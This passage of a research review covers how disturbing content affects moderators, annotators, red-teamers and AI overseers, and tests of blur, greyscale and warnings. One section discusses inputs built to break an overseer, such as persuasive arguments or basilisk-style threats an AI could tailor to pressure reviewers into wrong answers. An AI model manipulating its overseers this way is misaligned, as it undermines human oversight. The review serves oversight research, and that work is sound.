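Beliefs also changed more when people had to summarise or rewrite the message immediately (0.46) than when they only read or watched it (0.22). None of the experiments studied reviewers, but if the result applies to them, a red-teamer who writes up a chatbot's unsettling argument might be more affected than a colleague who only skims it. A summary that criticises the argument might have a different effect from one that repeats it.

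The evidence on behaviour was much weaker. At first, the texts seemed to increase antisocial behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations, but smaller experiments reported much larger effects. Genschow and colleagues' estimates imply that an experiment with 30 people per group would report an effect about half a standard deviation larger than one with 200 per group. This is likely in part because small experiments tend to get published only when they find a large effect. After correction for this pattern, the effect on antisocial behaviour disappeared.

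The estimated effect on cheating was 0.39, but its interval ran from −0.12 to 0.91. The few experiments that both measured cheating and confirmed a change in belief had a large average effect (0.94), but three of the four results behind that average came from the original 2008 paper.

Punishment is closer to a moderator's work, since moderators also decide how to respond to wrongdoing. Someone who doubts that people control their actions might punish them less. The nine experiments that tested this found slightly less punishment (−0.15), but the interval included zero (−0.36 to 0.07) and the effect disappeared after correction.

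Genschow and colleagues did not rule out an effect of the texts on behaviour. Some of the corrections rested on very few experiments, and a test of all the significant findings together was inconclusive. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a changed answer on a belief questionnaire as evidence of changed decisions.

### Falsehoods that moderators see again

Repetition makes statements seem more true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition also makes wrongdoing seem a little milder.

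Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested the effect on 199 moderators, most of them in India and the Philippines. During a work shift, the moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false. They then answered questionnaires and rated the accuracy of the original 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

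The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, an increase of only 3.2 percentage points (7.1% in relative terms). On the six-point accuracy scale, repetition raised ratings by 0.10 points. Whether a headline was actually true made a difference of 0.66 points, so the moderators relied on its content far more than on its familiarity.

The two percentages cover true and false headlines together, although Lin and colleagues summarise the 7.1% as an increase in belief in false claims. Repetition raised ratings of both kinds of headline by similar amounts. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in the threshold for calling something true, with little or no loss of the ability to tell true from false. Moderators would leave up more of the false claims they had seen before, but they would also wrongly remove fewer familiar true ones.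 If most of the familiar claims in a moderator's queue are false, the shift would mainly cause her to miss misinformation.

A second experiment tested a remedy on 239 other moderators. The control group again rated how interesting the first set of headlines was, while the accuracy group rated how accurate it was. Repeated false headlines later seemed slightly more accurate than new ones to the control group (by 0.09 points). The estimates imply that they seemed slightly less accurate to the accuracy group (by about 0.06 points).

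The difference between the two groups was 0.15 points, but its interval ran from 0.02 to 0.28, so the benefit could be very small. Another 50 moderators dropped out, and the researchers could not tell which group they had been in. Much larger experiments with the general public in India (997 people) and the Philippines (1,184) gave very similar results. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, also found no effect of repetition when people concentrated on accuracy.

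TaskUs employs the moderators in both of Lin and colleagues' experiments, and four of the paper's eight authors work there. The company's *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* presents the paper as the work of TaskUs' own research division. TaskUs has an interest in a cheap remedy, but the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data, so others can check the results more easily.

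It is less clear how long the remedy lasts. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations when people first did an unrelated task with the statements, but only 0.10 when they first judged whether the statements were true. This protection seems to fade after about two days, so a moderator who judged a claim on Monday might find it more believable on Thursday unless someone asks her about its accuracy again.

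General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference in the pooled studies. Telling people that a particular statement was false worked better, and on average made repeated statements seem less true than new ones. Feedback and information about unreliable sources appeared more effective than simple labels, although few studies had tested each method. A moderator without time to check claims might therefore benefit more from a fact-checker's verdict on the specific claim than from a general reminder to be sceptical.

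### Moderators who came to believe conspiracy theories

In 2019, Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* that some Facebook moderators had started to believe the conspiracy theories they reviewed. Former moderators said the content had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust or stop believing that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. Lin and colleagues cite this report as a reason for their research.

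The moderators may well be right about their own beliefs, but their testimony can't show how common such changes are, and they may be wrong about the cause. Some might have been open to these theories before they took the job, or have picked them up from friends or colleagues. As with distress, finding the cause would require questioning moderators before their first shift and again later, and comparing them with people in similar jobs who don't review conspiracy theories.

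The headline experiments do not confirm the testimony. Rating a headline a tenth of a point more accurate is very different from denying the Holocaust, and the moderators in the experiments had seen each repeated headline only once before. More repetitions could have a larger effect. But a long video also presents arguments and apparent evidence, so a moderator who comes to believe it may have been persuaded by those, not just by repetition.

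If a moderator does come to believe false claims she reviews, she may not notice her errors, because posts making those claims will no longer look like misinformation to her. She would also have no reason to report distress. Testing her on posts with known answers could still reveal the problem if her mistakes were concentrated on one conspiracy theory.

### How long the effects last, and whom they affect

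The effects of reading or writing about death or free will seem to weaken quickly. In 22 laboratories with more than 3,400 participants, Rife and colleagues had people write about either death or dental pain, then complete word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Writing about death brought death-related words to mind more easily, but the effect was weaker if people first read a short article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions about it. In the experiments on free will, belief fell by 0.38 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately, but by only 0.21 when people did another task first.

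The illusory truth effect lasts longer. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.46 standard deviations when people are tested immediately and 0.25 when they are tested more than a week later. Most of the experiments used trivia statements. The effect is smaller (0.17) for news headlines in general, which are closer to what moderators review.

But these averages could hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an upsetting argument has no effect on 99% of readers but raises the anxiety of the other 1% by two standard deviations. Average anxiety would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. A study would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably, far more than took part in *Many Labs 4*.

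Researchers could detect such harm more easily by counting the people who got much worse. If one reader in 1,000 would have got that much worse even without the text, a little over 1,000 people per group would usually be enough. Researchers would need to measure anxiety before and after the text, follow people long enough to catch delayed reactions, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

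The people most at risk may also be missing from the experiments. Genschow and colleagues included only studies of healthy adults, and Rife and colleagues recruited through their laboratories' usual participant pools. Someone whose parent has just died might react very differently to a text about death, and someone prone to obsessive worry might keep returning to an argument like Roko's basilisk. The illusory truth effect appears in both clinical and non-clinical groups, but it concerns belief in repeated statements and is weak evidence about who will find them distressing.

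The texts in these experiments were also short, and their writers did not know the readers. A moderator may spend months on one conspiracy theory, and an AI system could adapt an argument to an overseer's replies, so the weak effects of a single page don't rule out stronger effects from material that is longer, more persuasive or written for a particular person.

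## Disturbing content in AI oversight and in amplification trees

Overseers of AI systems read much of the same material as content moderators, as well as material written by models. Someone who labels training examples for a safety filter, software that blocks harmful requests and replies, may read threats and abuse for hours. Someone rating ordinary model outputs may come across one graphic reply among a hundred dull ones. A reviewer who checks how a chatbot treated a user in crisis may read a real person's plan for suicide. Red-teamers deliberately prompt models to produce disturbing content.

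Labelling for a filter closely resembles content moderation, so the surveys of moderators are probably a fair guide to it. Reviewing crisis conversations is more like conducting the interviews in the suicide risk study, where workers with more post-traumatic symptoms sometimes rated the danger lower. But a reviewer with a transcript can't ask the user a follow-up question, so she depends even more on noticing what is in it.

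### Surveys of annotators

Since at least 2021, AI developers have asked annotators how disturbing content affects them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) reports a survey of people who labelled toxic text. Compared with similar tasks without such text, 30.2% said the work harmed their wellbeing "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more", while 11.3% said it harmed them less.

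Those percentages could come from as few as 53 people. Annotators usually answered the survey several times, and Welbl and colleagues counted each person's most negative answer. An annotator with a 20% chance of reporting extra harm each time would have a 67% chance of being counted as harmed after five surveys. The total of 62% therefore doesn't mean that most annotators felt worse most of the time.

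DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports a much lower figure, with 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) saying their task harmed their wellbeing more than similar tasks without harmful language. These raters may have seen less harmful language. In two pilots, 120 raters tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules, and 106 of them believed they had seen no harmful language.

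Anthropic's early red-teaming project had separate tasks for attacking a model and for reviewing the resulting conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes a wellbeing survey based partly on two standard questionnaires about positive and negative feelings. Reviewers at first received it after every 100 conversations. Later writers have cited the project as evidence that red-teamers felt positive about their work, but the survey covered the review task, so the survey is weak evidence about how it feels to elicit harmful output.

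Ganguli and colleagues also told red-teamers to attempt only attacks within their personal risk tolerance. This protects the testers but may leave gaps in the results. If most testers avoid the subject of child abuse, a model may look safe on it because hardly anyone tested it. Developers could spot such gaps by recording how many attacks testers tried on each subject, as well as how many succeeded.

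### What is known about red-teamers

Red-teamers may have to pose as a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then judge how harmful the model's reply is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that red-teamers may also have to study hateful groups beforehand to learn how those groups behave. When the paper was written, there was little empirical research on how this work affects the people who do it.

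They also point out that red-teamers succeed by uncovering increasingly harmful content. If contrast affects red-teamers as it affects people judging faces and research proposals, an output that alarmed a tester in her first week may seem minor by her tenth. Developers could check this by having her rate some first-week outputs again.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues collect reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness among red-teamers. Most of the reports come from a study by Zhang and colleagues and from the press, so they don't show how common the symptoms are. Zhang and colleagues found that people felt worse about themselves the better they were at red-teaming.

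Much of the remaining argument is by analogy. Pendse and colleagues cite studies of American veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than others with similar exposure to violence. They infer that taking part in something harmful can hurt people more than watching it. Red-teaming differs from these cases because a red-teamer who types a racist prompt has not killed anyone and knows she is talking to a machine.

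A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed bodily signs of stress, even though they knew she was not real. The signs were weaker when participants could only exchange text with her, which is how many red-teamers work. These results make short-lived stress during red-teaming plausible but are not evidence of lasting harm.

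Pendse and colleagues also take their suggested remedies from other jobs. Actors, for example, use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance, and red-teamers could do something similar after playing a terrorist. The suggestion is sensible, but they report no trial of it with red-teamers. They also argue that distress could make red-teamers less inventive, citing research that links persistent, uncontrollable stress to lower creativity, but leave the effect on the quality of red-teaming for future research.

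*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its 20 participants had attended regional universities in South Korea, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able. In a single session of two to two and a half hours, each participant tried to get language models to express that stereotype. Before and after the task, they answered questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and attitudes to their own group. The red-teaming caused stress and negative thoughts about the group, but participants also felt empowered by their role in protecting others.

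Because all 20 participants did the red-teaming, the study can't separate the effect of the insults from the effect of a long, demanding session with a chatbot. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who reported symptoms such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. This precaution was reasonable, but the results may understate the effect on more vulnerable testers as a result.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Those raters may have been more sensitive, recognising insults that outsiders missed. They may also have had a lower threshold for calling anything about their group harmful. Adding harmless conversations about the group would help separate these explanations, because a lower threshold would raise the harm ratings of those conversations too.

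### Inputs that break an overseer

Alignment researchers have long worried that unusual inputs could make an overseer fail, but they mostly worry about persuasion or manipulation rather than distress. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop amplification, defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. His example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group's work.

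Christiano distinguishes attacks from rare, random failures. If one copy in a million turns destructive by chance, a large group of copies can overrule it. But if ten copies all read the same persuasive argument, he expects all ten to go wrong.

Christiano's proposed solution, security amplification, combines people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The group splits a question into ever simpler pieces, in the hope that the final pieces are too simple to contain an attack. This can work only if the simplest successful attack is more complex than the simplest questions the group has to answer. He concedes that the group would also lose some abilities, since nobody can translate a sentence well without seeing all of it.

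Christiano suggests looking for simple attacks by brute force. He estimates that ten people, each producing a query every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries contain no attack, but not assuming the same of 10³⁰. Ten people would need 50 years to produce 100 million queries at that pace, but he expects that each attempt could generate many queries at once and that people would have to test only the promising ones.

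An upset overseer doesn't fit this definition of an attack. Suppose the torture scene on page 40 makes her skim and answer "fiction". She is still cooperating, but her mistake isn't random, because other copies of her would probably make it too. A search only for uncooperative behaviour would miss the mistake, because her answer is still polite.

Christiano briefly mentions distress elsewhere. He imagines a person who panics over a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. One defence he suggests is to ask about many random variants of the same case. This would help if a particular phrase caused the panic, but it would help less if the subject itself did, because every variant would still be about torture.

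Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, is more pessimistic about overseers. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai suspects that people likewise judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations. Dai's examples of exploitation include conspiracy theories and cults, so this argument is also mainly about misleading inputs.

Other researchers have replied that people can reason deliberately and notice when an intuition seems wrong. Dai answers that intuition and deliberate reasoning can fail together, for instance when people reason their way to a conclusion they already want. Distress might make this more likely, because checking an intuition step by step is probably the kind of demanding task that stress can impair. But the stress experiments described earlier did not test whether people could catch a bad intuition.

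A threat could work through fear and reasoning at once. An overseer might read a message like Roko's basilisk, which threatens her with torture unless she gives a particular answer. She might obey because she panics, or because she calmly decides the risk isn't worth taking. Rest or a colleague's support might help with the panic, but neither would refute the argument for obeying.

### Fresh copies and working people

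In idealized HCH, every copy starts in the same state, answers one question and stops. Disturbing material can therefore change an answer only through effects that arise while a copy is working on that question, not through nightmares, numbness that builds over a year or dread of the next shift.

A paid overseer remembers the previous item when she reviews the next one and returns to the work the next day, so the evidence from earlier sections applies differently to AI oversight than to amplification trees.

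| Evidence | Fresh copy answering one question | Paid overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors judging gruesome photographs | Fits well, because the copy judges the material that upsets her | Fits well |
| Thinking after stress or violent film | Fits only if she keeps working on the question after the upsetting part | Fits the next items in her queue |
| Contrast between mild and severe items | Applies only to items within the question | Applies across the whole queue |
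| Texts that change beliefs | Fits if she reads the text while answering | Fits, and the new belief may last |
| Intrusions and repeated exposure | Mostly irrelevant | Fits over days and weeks |
| Symptoms among moderators and investigators | Irrelevant unless she had them before the copying | Fits over months and years |

The surveys of moderators matter much less for HCH than the experiments with mock jurors. Those experiments had mixed results. They give developers a reason to test whether a disturbing page changes an overseer's answer, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would.

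A fresh copy isn't necessarily calm, because it starts with the original person's reactions. If she had moderated violent videos for three years, every copy would have her numbness and her standards. If she had never seen such material, any copy given the worst page in the tree would read it without experience, and no copy could get used to it. Who is copied, and when, would therefore affect the whole tree.

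Any system that developers build will learn from people at work. In the 2018 experiments, amplification needed at most 24,000 decisions. At one decision a minute, these would take a single person 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Her standards could drift in that time, and the model that imitates her would then learn a mixture of her early and late standards.

Developers could divide the decisions among 20 people, so that each worked for half a week. Each person's standards would have less time to drift, but the model would learn from a group whose standards may differ. More people would also see the material. Rest afterwards would help the overseers but would not correct the model, which would keep reproducing any mistakes it had learned.

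### When reviewers make the same mistake

Asking several people the same question can protect against one person's temporary lapse in judgment. How well this works depends on whether their errors are independent.

Suppose that a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time on ordinary content and 8% of the time on disturbing content. These figures are invented. If three reviewers vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are. With an individual error rate of p, the chance of this is:

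3p²(1 − p) + p³

With an individual error rate of 5%, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and with a rate of 8%, about 1.8% of the time. Voting would more than make up for the effect of the disturbing content.

Now suppose the extra errors have a common cause. On about 3.2% of disturbing items, the material sickens all three reviewers and they all give the same wrong answer. On the rest, each reviewer is independently wrong the usual 5% of the time. Each still has an overall error rate of 8%, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the majority is now wrong about 3.9% of the time, more than twice as often as with independent errors.

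| | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | 5% | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| Disturbing content, independent errors | 8% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Disturbing content, extra errors shared | 8% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

If 3.2% of items mislead every reviewer, adding reviewers can't lower the error rate below 3.2%. Going from three reviewers to nine would expose six more people to each disturbing item and lower the error rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

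Shared errors also make agreement misleading. With shared errors, all three reviewers would be wrong together on about 3.2% of disturbing items, roughly 60 times the rate of about 0.05% expected if their errors were independent. A manager who sent only split votes to a senior colleague would never catch these mistakes, because the reviewers would all agree.

Exact copies in HCH would do even worse. Three copies in the same state reading the same page would probably share their ordinary errors as well as their emotional ones, so the majority could be wrong almost 8% of the time. Voting helps most when the voters differ, so a panel could include someone who tends to become lenient when upset and someone who tends to become strict, whose errors would sometimes cancel out. But a developer would need to know how each person reacts to choose such a panel, and the evidence on individual differences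 is too weak to predict that.

Real reviewers' errors are probably partly shared. Reviewers differ in their histories and tolerance for gore, but most people find the same few things horrifying. How well voting works depends on how often upset reviewers are wrong about the same item, which surveys of individual distress can't measure.

### How to test overseers directly

The surveys of AI annotators and red-teamers measured how people felt but did not compare this with the accuracy of their answers. A direct test would be easier in AI oversight than in asylum hearings or criminal trials, because researchers can write the conversations and so know the correct answers. They could write a graphic and a plain version of each conversation, with the same facts. In both, the overseer might have to say whether the user names a real person, or whether the steps he describes would work.

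Researchers should have each participant answer a single question and then leave, to imitate fresh copies. They would need about 1,060 answers to each version to reliably detect a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, so they would have to recruit about 2,100 people. The correct answer to some questions should be "harmless", so that researchers can tell lost sensitivity from a shifted threshold.

Studying paid overseers requires a longer experiment. Researchers could randomly assign new overseers to a mild queue or a more disturbing one within the job's normal limits. Every week, both groups would judge the same kinds of conversations, with known correct judgments. Errors that appeared only right after a graphic item would suggest a short-lived effect, while errors that grew over the weeks on all kinds of items would suggest drift or fatigue. The researchers would also have to track who quit.

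The same materials could show whether reviewers make errors on the same conversations. Suppose three people separately judge each of 500 graphic conversations. With the invented rates above, all three would be wrong on about 16 conversations if the extra errors were shared, but probably on none or one if all errors were independent. Some conversations will be hard for everyone for reasons unrelated to emotion, so other groups of three should judge the plain versions. Only shared errors beyond those found on the plain versions would be evidence of a shared emotional bias.

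Red-teaming has no answer key, so it needs a different measure. Researchers could randomly assign testers to spend a morning on either violent or dull subjects, then have them all attack the same unfamiliar model on an unrelated subject that afternoon. Judges who didn't know the assignments would count the distinct weaknesses each tester found. If the testers assigned violent subjects found fewer, this would support the claim that distress makes red-teamers less inventive.

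## Blurring, greyscale, warnings and other changes to what the reviewer sees

The most direct way to protect reviewers from a disturbing picture is to show them less of it. Employers can blur the picture, remove its colour or put a warning in front of it. In 2019 Facebook gave its moderators settings to blur images and video or mute the sound.

But the details that upset a reviewer are often the ones she needs. A blurred red patch on a shirt could be a wound or a spilled drink. An analyst who has to judge whether someone is under 18 needs to see the face and body. Hiding detail should make harmful and harmless images harder to tell apart, which in signal detection terms is lower sensitivity (d′). It could also shift the reviewer's threshold for calling an image harmful, because she has to decide how to treat unclear ones. A tool could therefore look helpful in a test that measures only her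 mood, even if it makes her worse at the job.

### How much blur a reviewer can see through

In *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018), Dang, Riedl and Lease asked how little of an image a reviewer could see and still identify it correctly. They proposed testing two strengths of Gaussian blur, which replaces each point in an image with an average of the points around it. They also designed ways for reviewers to lift the stronger blur. The paper is a plan, so it has no results on how blur affects accuracy or wellbeing.

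Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, ran the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant used one of six designs to classify nine images (three sexual, three violent or gory, and three safe), then answered questions about their feelings. The table shows how each design affected accuracy and how many people agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by the work.

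| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, lifted from small areas by clicking | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, lifted from small areas by moving the mouse over them | +0.4 | 18% |

Of the two fixed designs, the stronger blur went with less expected exhaustion but many more mistakes. When people could lift the blur, their accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy without blur. Completion times did not differ significantly between any of the designs. Das and colleagues recommended the design in which the blur returns when the mouse moves away.

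The evidence that this design protects people is much weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Participants saw only nine images before predicting how exhausting a full-time job would feel. The published percentages fit groups of only 30 to 38 people, so 40% and 18% probably mean 12 of 30 and 7 of 38. Overall exhaustion differed significantly between the mouse-over design and no blur, and positive mood increased significantly with the slider. But comfort and negative mood did not differ significantly between designs, and with so many comparisons, one or two significant results could easily arise by chance.

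Das and colleagues counted clicks and mouse movements, which also leaves it unclear how much of each image people avoided seeing. Someone who moves the mouse across the whole picture sees all of it in pieces. A reviewer who lifts the blur whenever she is unsure is spared a clear view only of the images she can recognise through it. Blurring would still help with obvious gore, but not with a borderline image that she has to inspect closely.

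The researchers removed ambiguous images from the experiment. The accuracy score also combined two kinds of error, missing gore and calling safe images graphic, so it can't show whether people became worse at telling graphic images from safe ones or changed how readily they called an image graphic.

### Greyscale and blur with working reviewers

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blurring on moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then spent two weeks reviewing either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37). At the end of each period they rated their positive and negative mood.

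Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur, while negative mood did not change significantly with either. Moderators said greyscale softened the images and blur was frustrating to work with. Accuracy did not change significantly under blur, although Das and colleagues cite the study as having found a decline. The blur test included only 37 people, so a modest decline could have gone undetected.

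All the moderators saw the unmodified images first, so the second two weeks may have differed for other reasons, such as less disturbing images in the queue. Moderators might also have reported feeling better because they expected the new tool to help. But expectation can't easily explain why blur lowered positive mood, unless moderators expected less from blur than from greyscale.

The Google moderators may have disliked blur because of the work of uncovering images. Uncovering nine images once is little trouble, but if each took two seconds, a moderator with 1,500 items in a shift would spend up to 50 minutes on it. Das and colleagues suggest in one place that the moderators disliked blur because they couldn't lift it, but they also write that the moderators could see the original image by moving the mouse over it.

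### Two larger experiments on fixed blur and greyscale

Lewitzka and colleagues ran the most careful tests, using a simulated moderation task with 32 images. Twenty-four were disturbing, and 14 of those clearly broke the rules. The other eight were harmless, although five looked ambiguous, such as one of a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injuries. Participants said whether each image broke a rule and, if so, which one. They rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task, then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

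In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see all the images unmodified, in greyscale or blurred. The task made people more anxious and worsened their mood, but by similar amounts in all three groups. Under the researchers' default assumptions, the mood and anxiety results were about 17 to 25 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did.

Blur also did not reduce intrusions. The blur group had an estimated 42% more intrusions than the group that saw unmodified images, with an interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller benefit.

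In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy percent chose unmodified images, 16% greyscale and 14% blur. About half of those who chose unmodified images said they wanted to judge accurately.

Again, the choice made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or the number of intrusions. Negative mood rose slightly less among people who chose a modified format (0.18 standard deviations), but the interval included zero. These people rated their intrusions 0.31 standard deviations more distressing. Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that more sensitive people chose to hide detail. If so, similar results in the two groups could conceal a benefit, because the sensitive group might have done worse with unmodified images. The first experiment avoided this problem by using random assignment, and it showed no benefit either.

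Nevertheless, about two thirds of the participants who chose greyscale, and half of those who chose blur, said it made the images less upsetting. They had not seen the originals, so they could only guess how upsetting those would have been.

### Whether viewers imagine what they can't see

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that viewers may fill in the missing details. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground might imagine a corpse when the person is only asleep, or take a dark liquid in a greyscale picture for blood. The imagined version could be as upsetting as the real one, and the effort of imagining it might make it easier to remember.

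Some evidence supports this. In the first experiment, people who saw blurred images rated their effort to imagine the details at 3.76 out of 4, while those who saw greyscale images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.80. But working out what a picture shows is part of the task, and the effort does not mean that people imagined something worse than the truth. In the second experiment, people who chose modified images also pictured them less vividly afterwards than people who chose unmodified ones.

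A simpler explanation is that the blur hid too little. Lewitzka and colleagues had adjusted it until people in a pilot test could tell what the images showed, because the task required it. If knowing that a picture shows a corpse is what upsets the viewer, a blur that still lets her classify the picture will leave much of the harm in place.

An experiment could test the two explanations by asking viewers of blurred images to describe what they saw. Descriptions of injuries that were not in the originals would support the imagination hypothesis. Accurate descriptions from viewers who were just as upset would suggest recognising the subject was enough to upset them.

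### What these experiments can show about accuracy

In the first experiment, participants in every format correctly flagged an average of 13.4 to 13.6 of the 14 clear violations, and the averages in the second were similar. Blur and greyscale could still reduce accuracy, but the way Lewitzka and colleagues selected images and participants made any reduction hard to detect. They also adjusted the blur and chose images that people had judged in much the same way in every format.

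Of the 369 people in the first experiment, they also excluded 40 who had misjudged at least one of the eight harmless images and 15 who had misjudged more than three of the clear violations. If blur led someone to see an injury on the soldier's body, that person was excluded. Everyone who remained had a false alarm rate of zero on the harmless images, so the results can't show whether blur changed sensitivity or the threshold.

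The exclusions don't necessarily favour blur. The three groups ended up with 102 to 104 people each, so if they started out the same size, each lost about the same number. The rule was also a reasonable way to remove people who weren't paying attention. The second experiment had a less strict rule, because people could misjudge the ambiguous images and remain in the analysis, but its participants chose their own format.

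Greyscale might also change a decision without changing the reviewer's mood. In Salerno's experiments, gruesome photographs swayed mock jurors only when shown in colour. A moderator applying a rule about how graphic an image is might therefore be more lenient in greyscale, even if she still recognises every wound. A test that used only images almost everyone agrees break the rules could not detect this leniency.

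### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict partly because they found benefits on different measures. Greyscale at Google and the slider on Mechanical Turk both raised positive mood, but none of the blur or greyscale experiments found a significant fall in negative mood. The scale Das and colleagues used counts feeling alert, attentive, active, determined and inspired as positive mood. A slider gives people something to do, so it could raise these ratings without making a picture of a corpse any less upsetting.

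Control may matter too. Participants in the second experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues made one choice for all 32 images, while people with a slider could adjust each image. To test whether control helps, researchers could pair each slider user with someone who sees the same images sharpen and blur at the same moments but can't change them. If only the slider users felt better, control would be the more likely cause, since both groups would have seen the same detail.

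It is harder to say whether professionals respond differently from online workers. Only 5% to 8% of participants in the experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues reported any moderation experience, and a professional who sees thousands of images might benefit from an effect too small to notice over 32 images. But the test on professionals at Google also compared people's ratings with their own earlier ones, while Lewitzka and colleagues compared separate groups. People who have just spent two weeks with colour images may rate greyscale images in comparison with them. The better result at Google could therefore come from the participants, the length of the test or the method of comparison. Randomly assigning working moderators to greyscale or colour, and adding items with known answers to their queues, would help separate these explanations.

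### Imagining bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. In theory, feeling further from an image makes it less upsetting. The technique hides nothing, so it should not reduce accuracy. In a meta-analysis of 100 studies, techniques that create psychological distance had a moderate effect on emotion, about 0.52 standard deviations.

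McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested the advice on 202 people in a similar moderation task. Half imagined the glass and received three reminders. Anxiety, mood and the number of intrusions changed by about the same amount in both groups. For example, on a scale from 6 to 24, anxiety rose by 4.7 points with the glass and 5.2 without it. The experiment recorded people's decisions about the images, but its main results do not compare the groups' accuracy.

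The technique may have had one benefit. People who imagined the glass rated their intrusions as less vivid (4.8 against 5.6 out of 7), less unwanted and less intrusive. The first two differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing eight characteristics. McDonough and colleagues still advise against recommending the technique because it did not consistently reduce harm.

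The vividness result may be partly misleading, because only people who had at least one intrusion rated vividness. Judging from the published statistics, 80 of the 100 people in the glass group gave ratings, but only 68 of the 102 in the control group did. If imagining the glass gave about 13 people a faint intrusion (3 out of 7 for vividness) that they would not otherwise have had, and changed nothing for the rest, the group's average would fall from 5.6 to about 5.2 without anyone being better off. That is roughly half of the observed difference, and the other half could still be a real benefit.

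The glass also did not make people feel further from the images, perhaps because a screen already creates some distance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against other distancing techniques, such as imagining the picture moving away.

Anxiety rose by about 6.2 points during the task among people who said the glass had helped, and by about 3.7 points among people who said it hadn't. The first group may have been more sensitive and more eager to believe the glass protected them. This comparison was unplanned and involved only 100 people, but it is another reason for employers not to judge a protective tool only by asking reviewers whether they like it.

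### Warnings before disturbing material

A warning leaves the material unchanged but gives the reviewer a moment to prepare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the experiments on warnings and found that they did not change how people felt about the negative material, but reliably made people feel worse while waiting for it.

The meta-analysis found that warnings also had no effect on how well people learned from or understood the material, which was the closest it came to measuring moderation accuracy. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, however, 44% of students thought a warning would improve their own comprehension, and 12% thought it would impair it.

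These results apply only loosely to a moderator's queue. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, the meta-analysis included only warnings that content might bring back memories or emotions from a person's past, and excluded general notices such as film ratings. A label reading "beheading, 40 seconds" might work differently, because it describes what the moderator is about to judge. It might also bias her towards seeing a beheading in an unclear image.

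Bridgland and colleagues found that warnings either had no effect on whether people engaged with negative material or made them more likely to engage with it. Supporters also argue that warnings let people avoid material that could harm them, and 48% of the students surveyed expected a warning to make them avoid negative material. A moderator usually can't act on a warning unless her employer lets her pass the item to someone else. Without that option, warnings on several hundred items could add an unpleasant wait before each one.

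Warnings may not be harmful overall. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* describes six experiments in which Sanson and colleagues found that warnings neither meaningfully helped nor harmed people, as measured by negative mood, intrusive thoughts and avoidance. Combining a warning with blur doesn't seem to protect people either. Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister reported in 2023 that Instagram's sensitive-content screens made people anxious beforehand but did not soften their reactions to negative content.

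### Muted sound, text and smaller pictures

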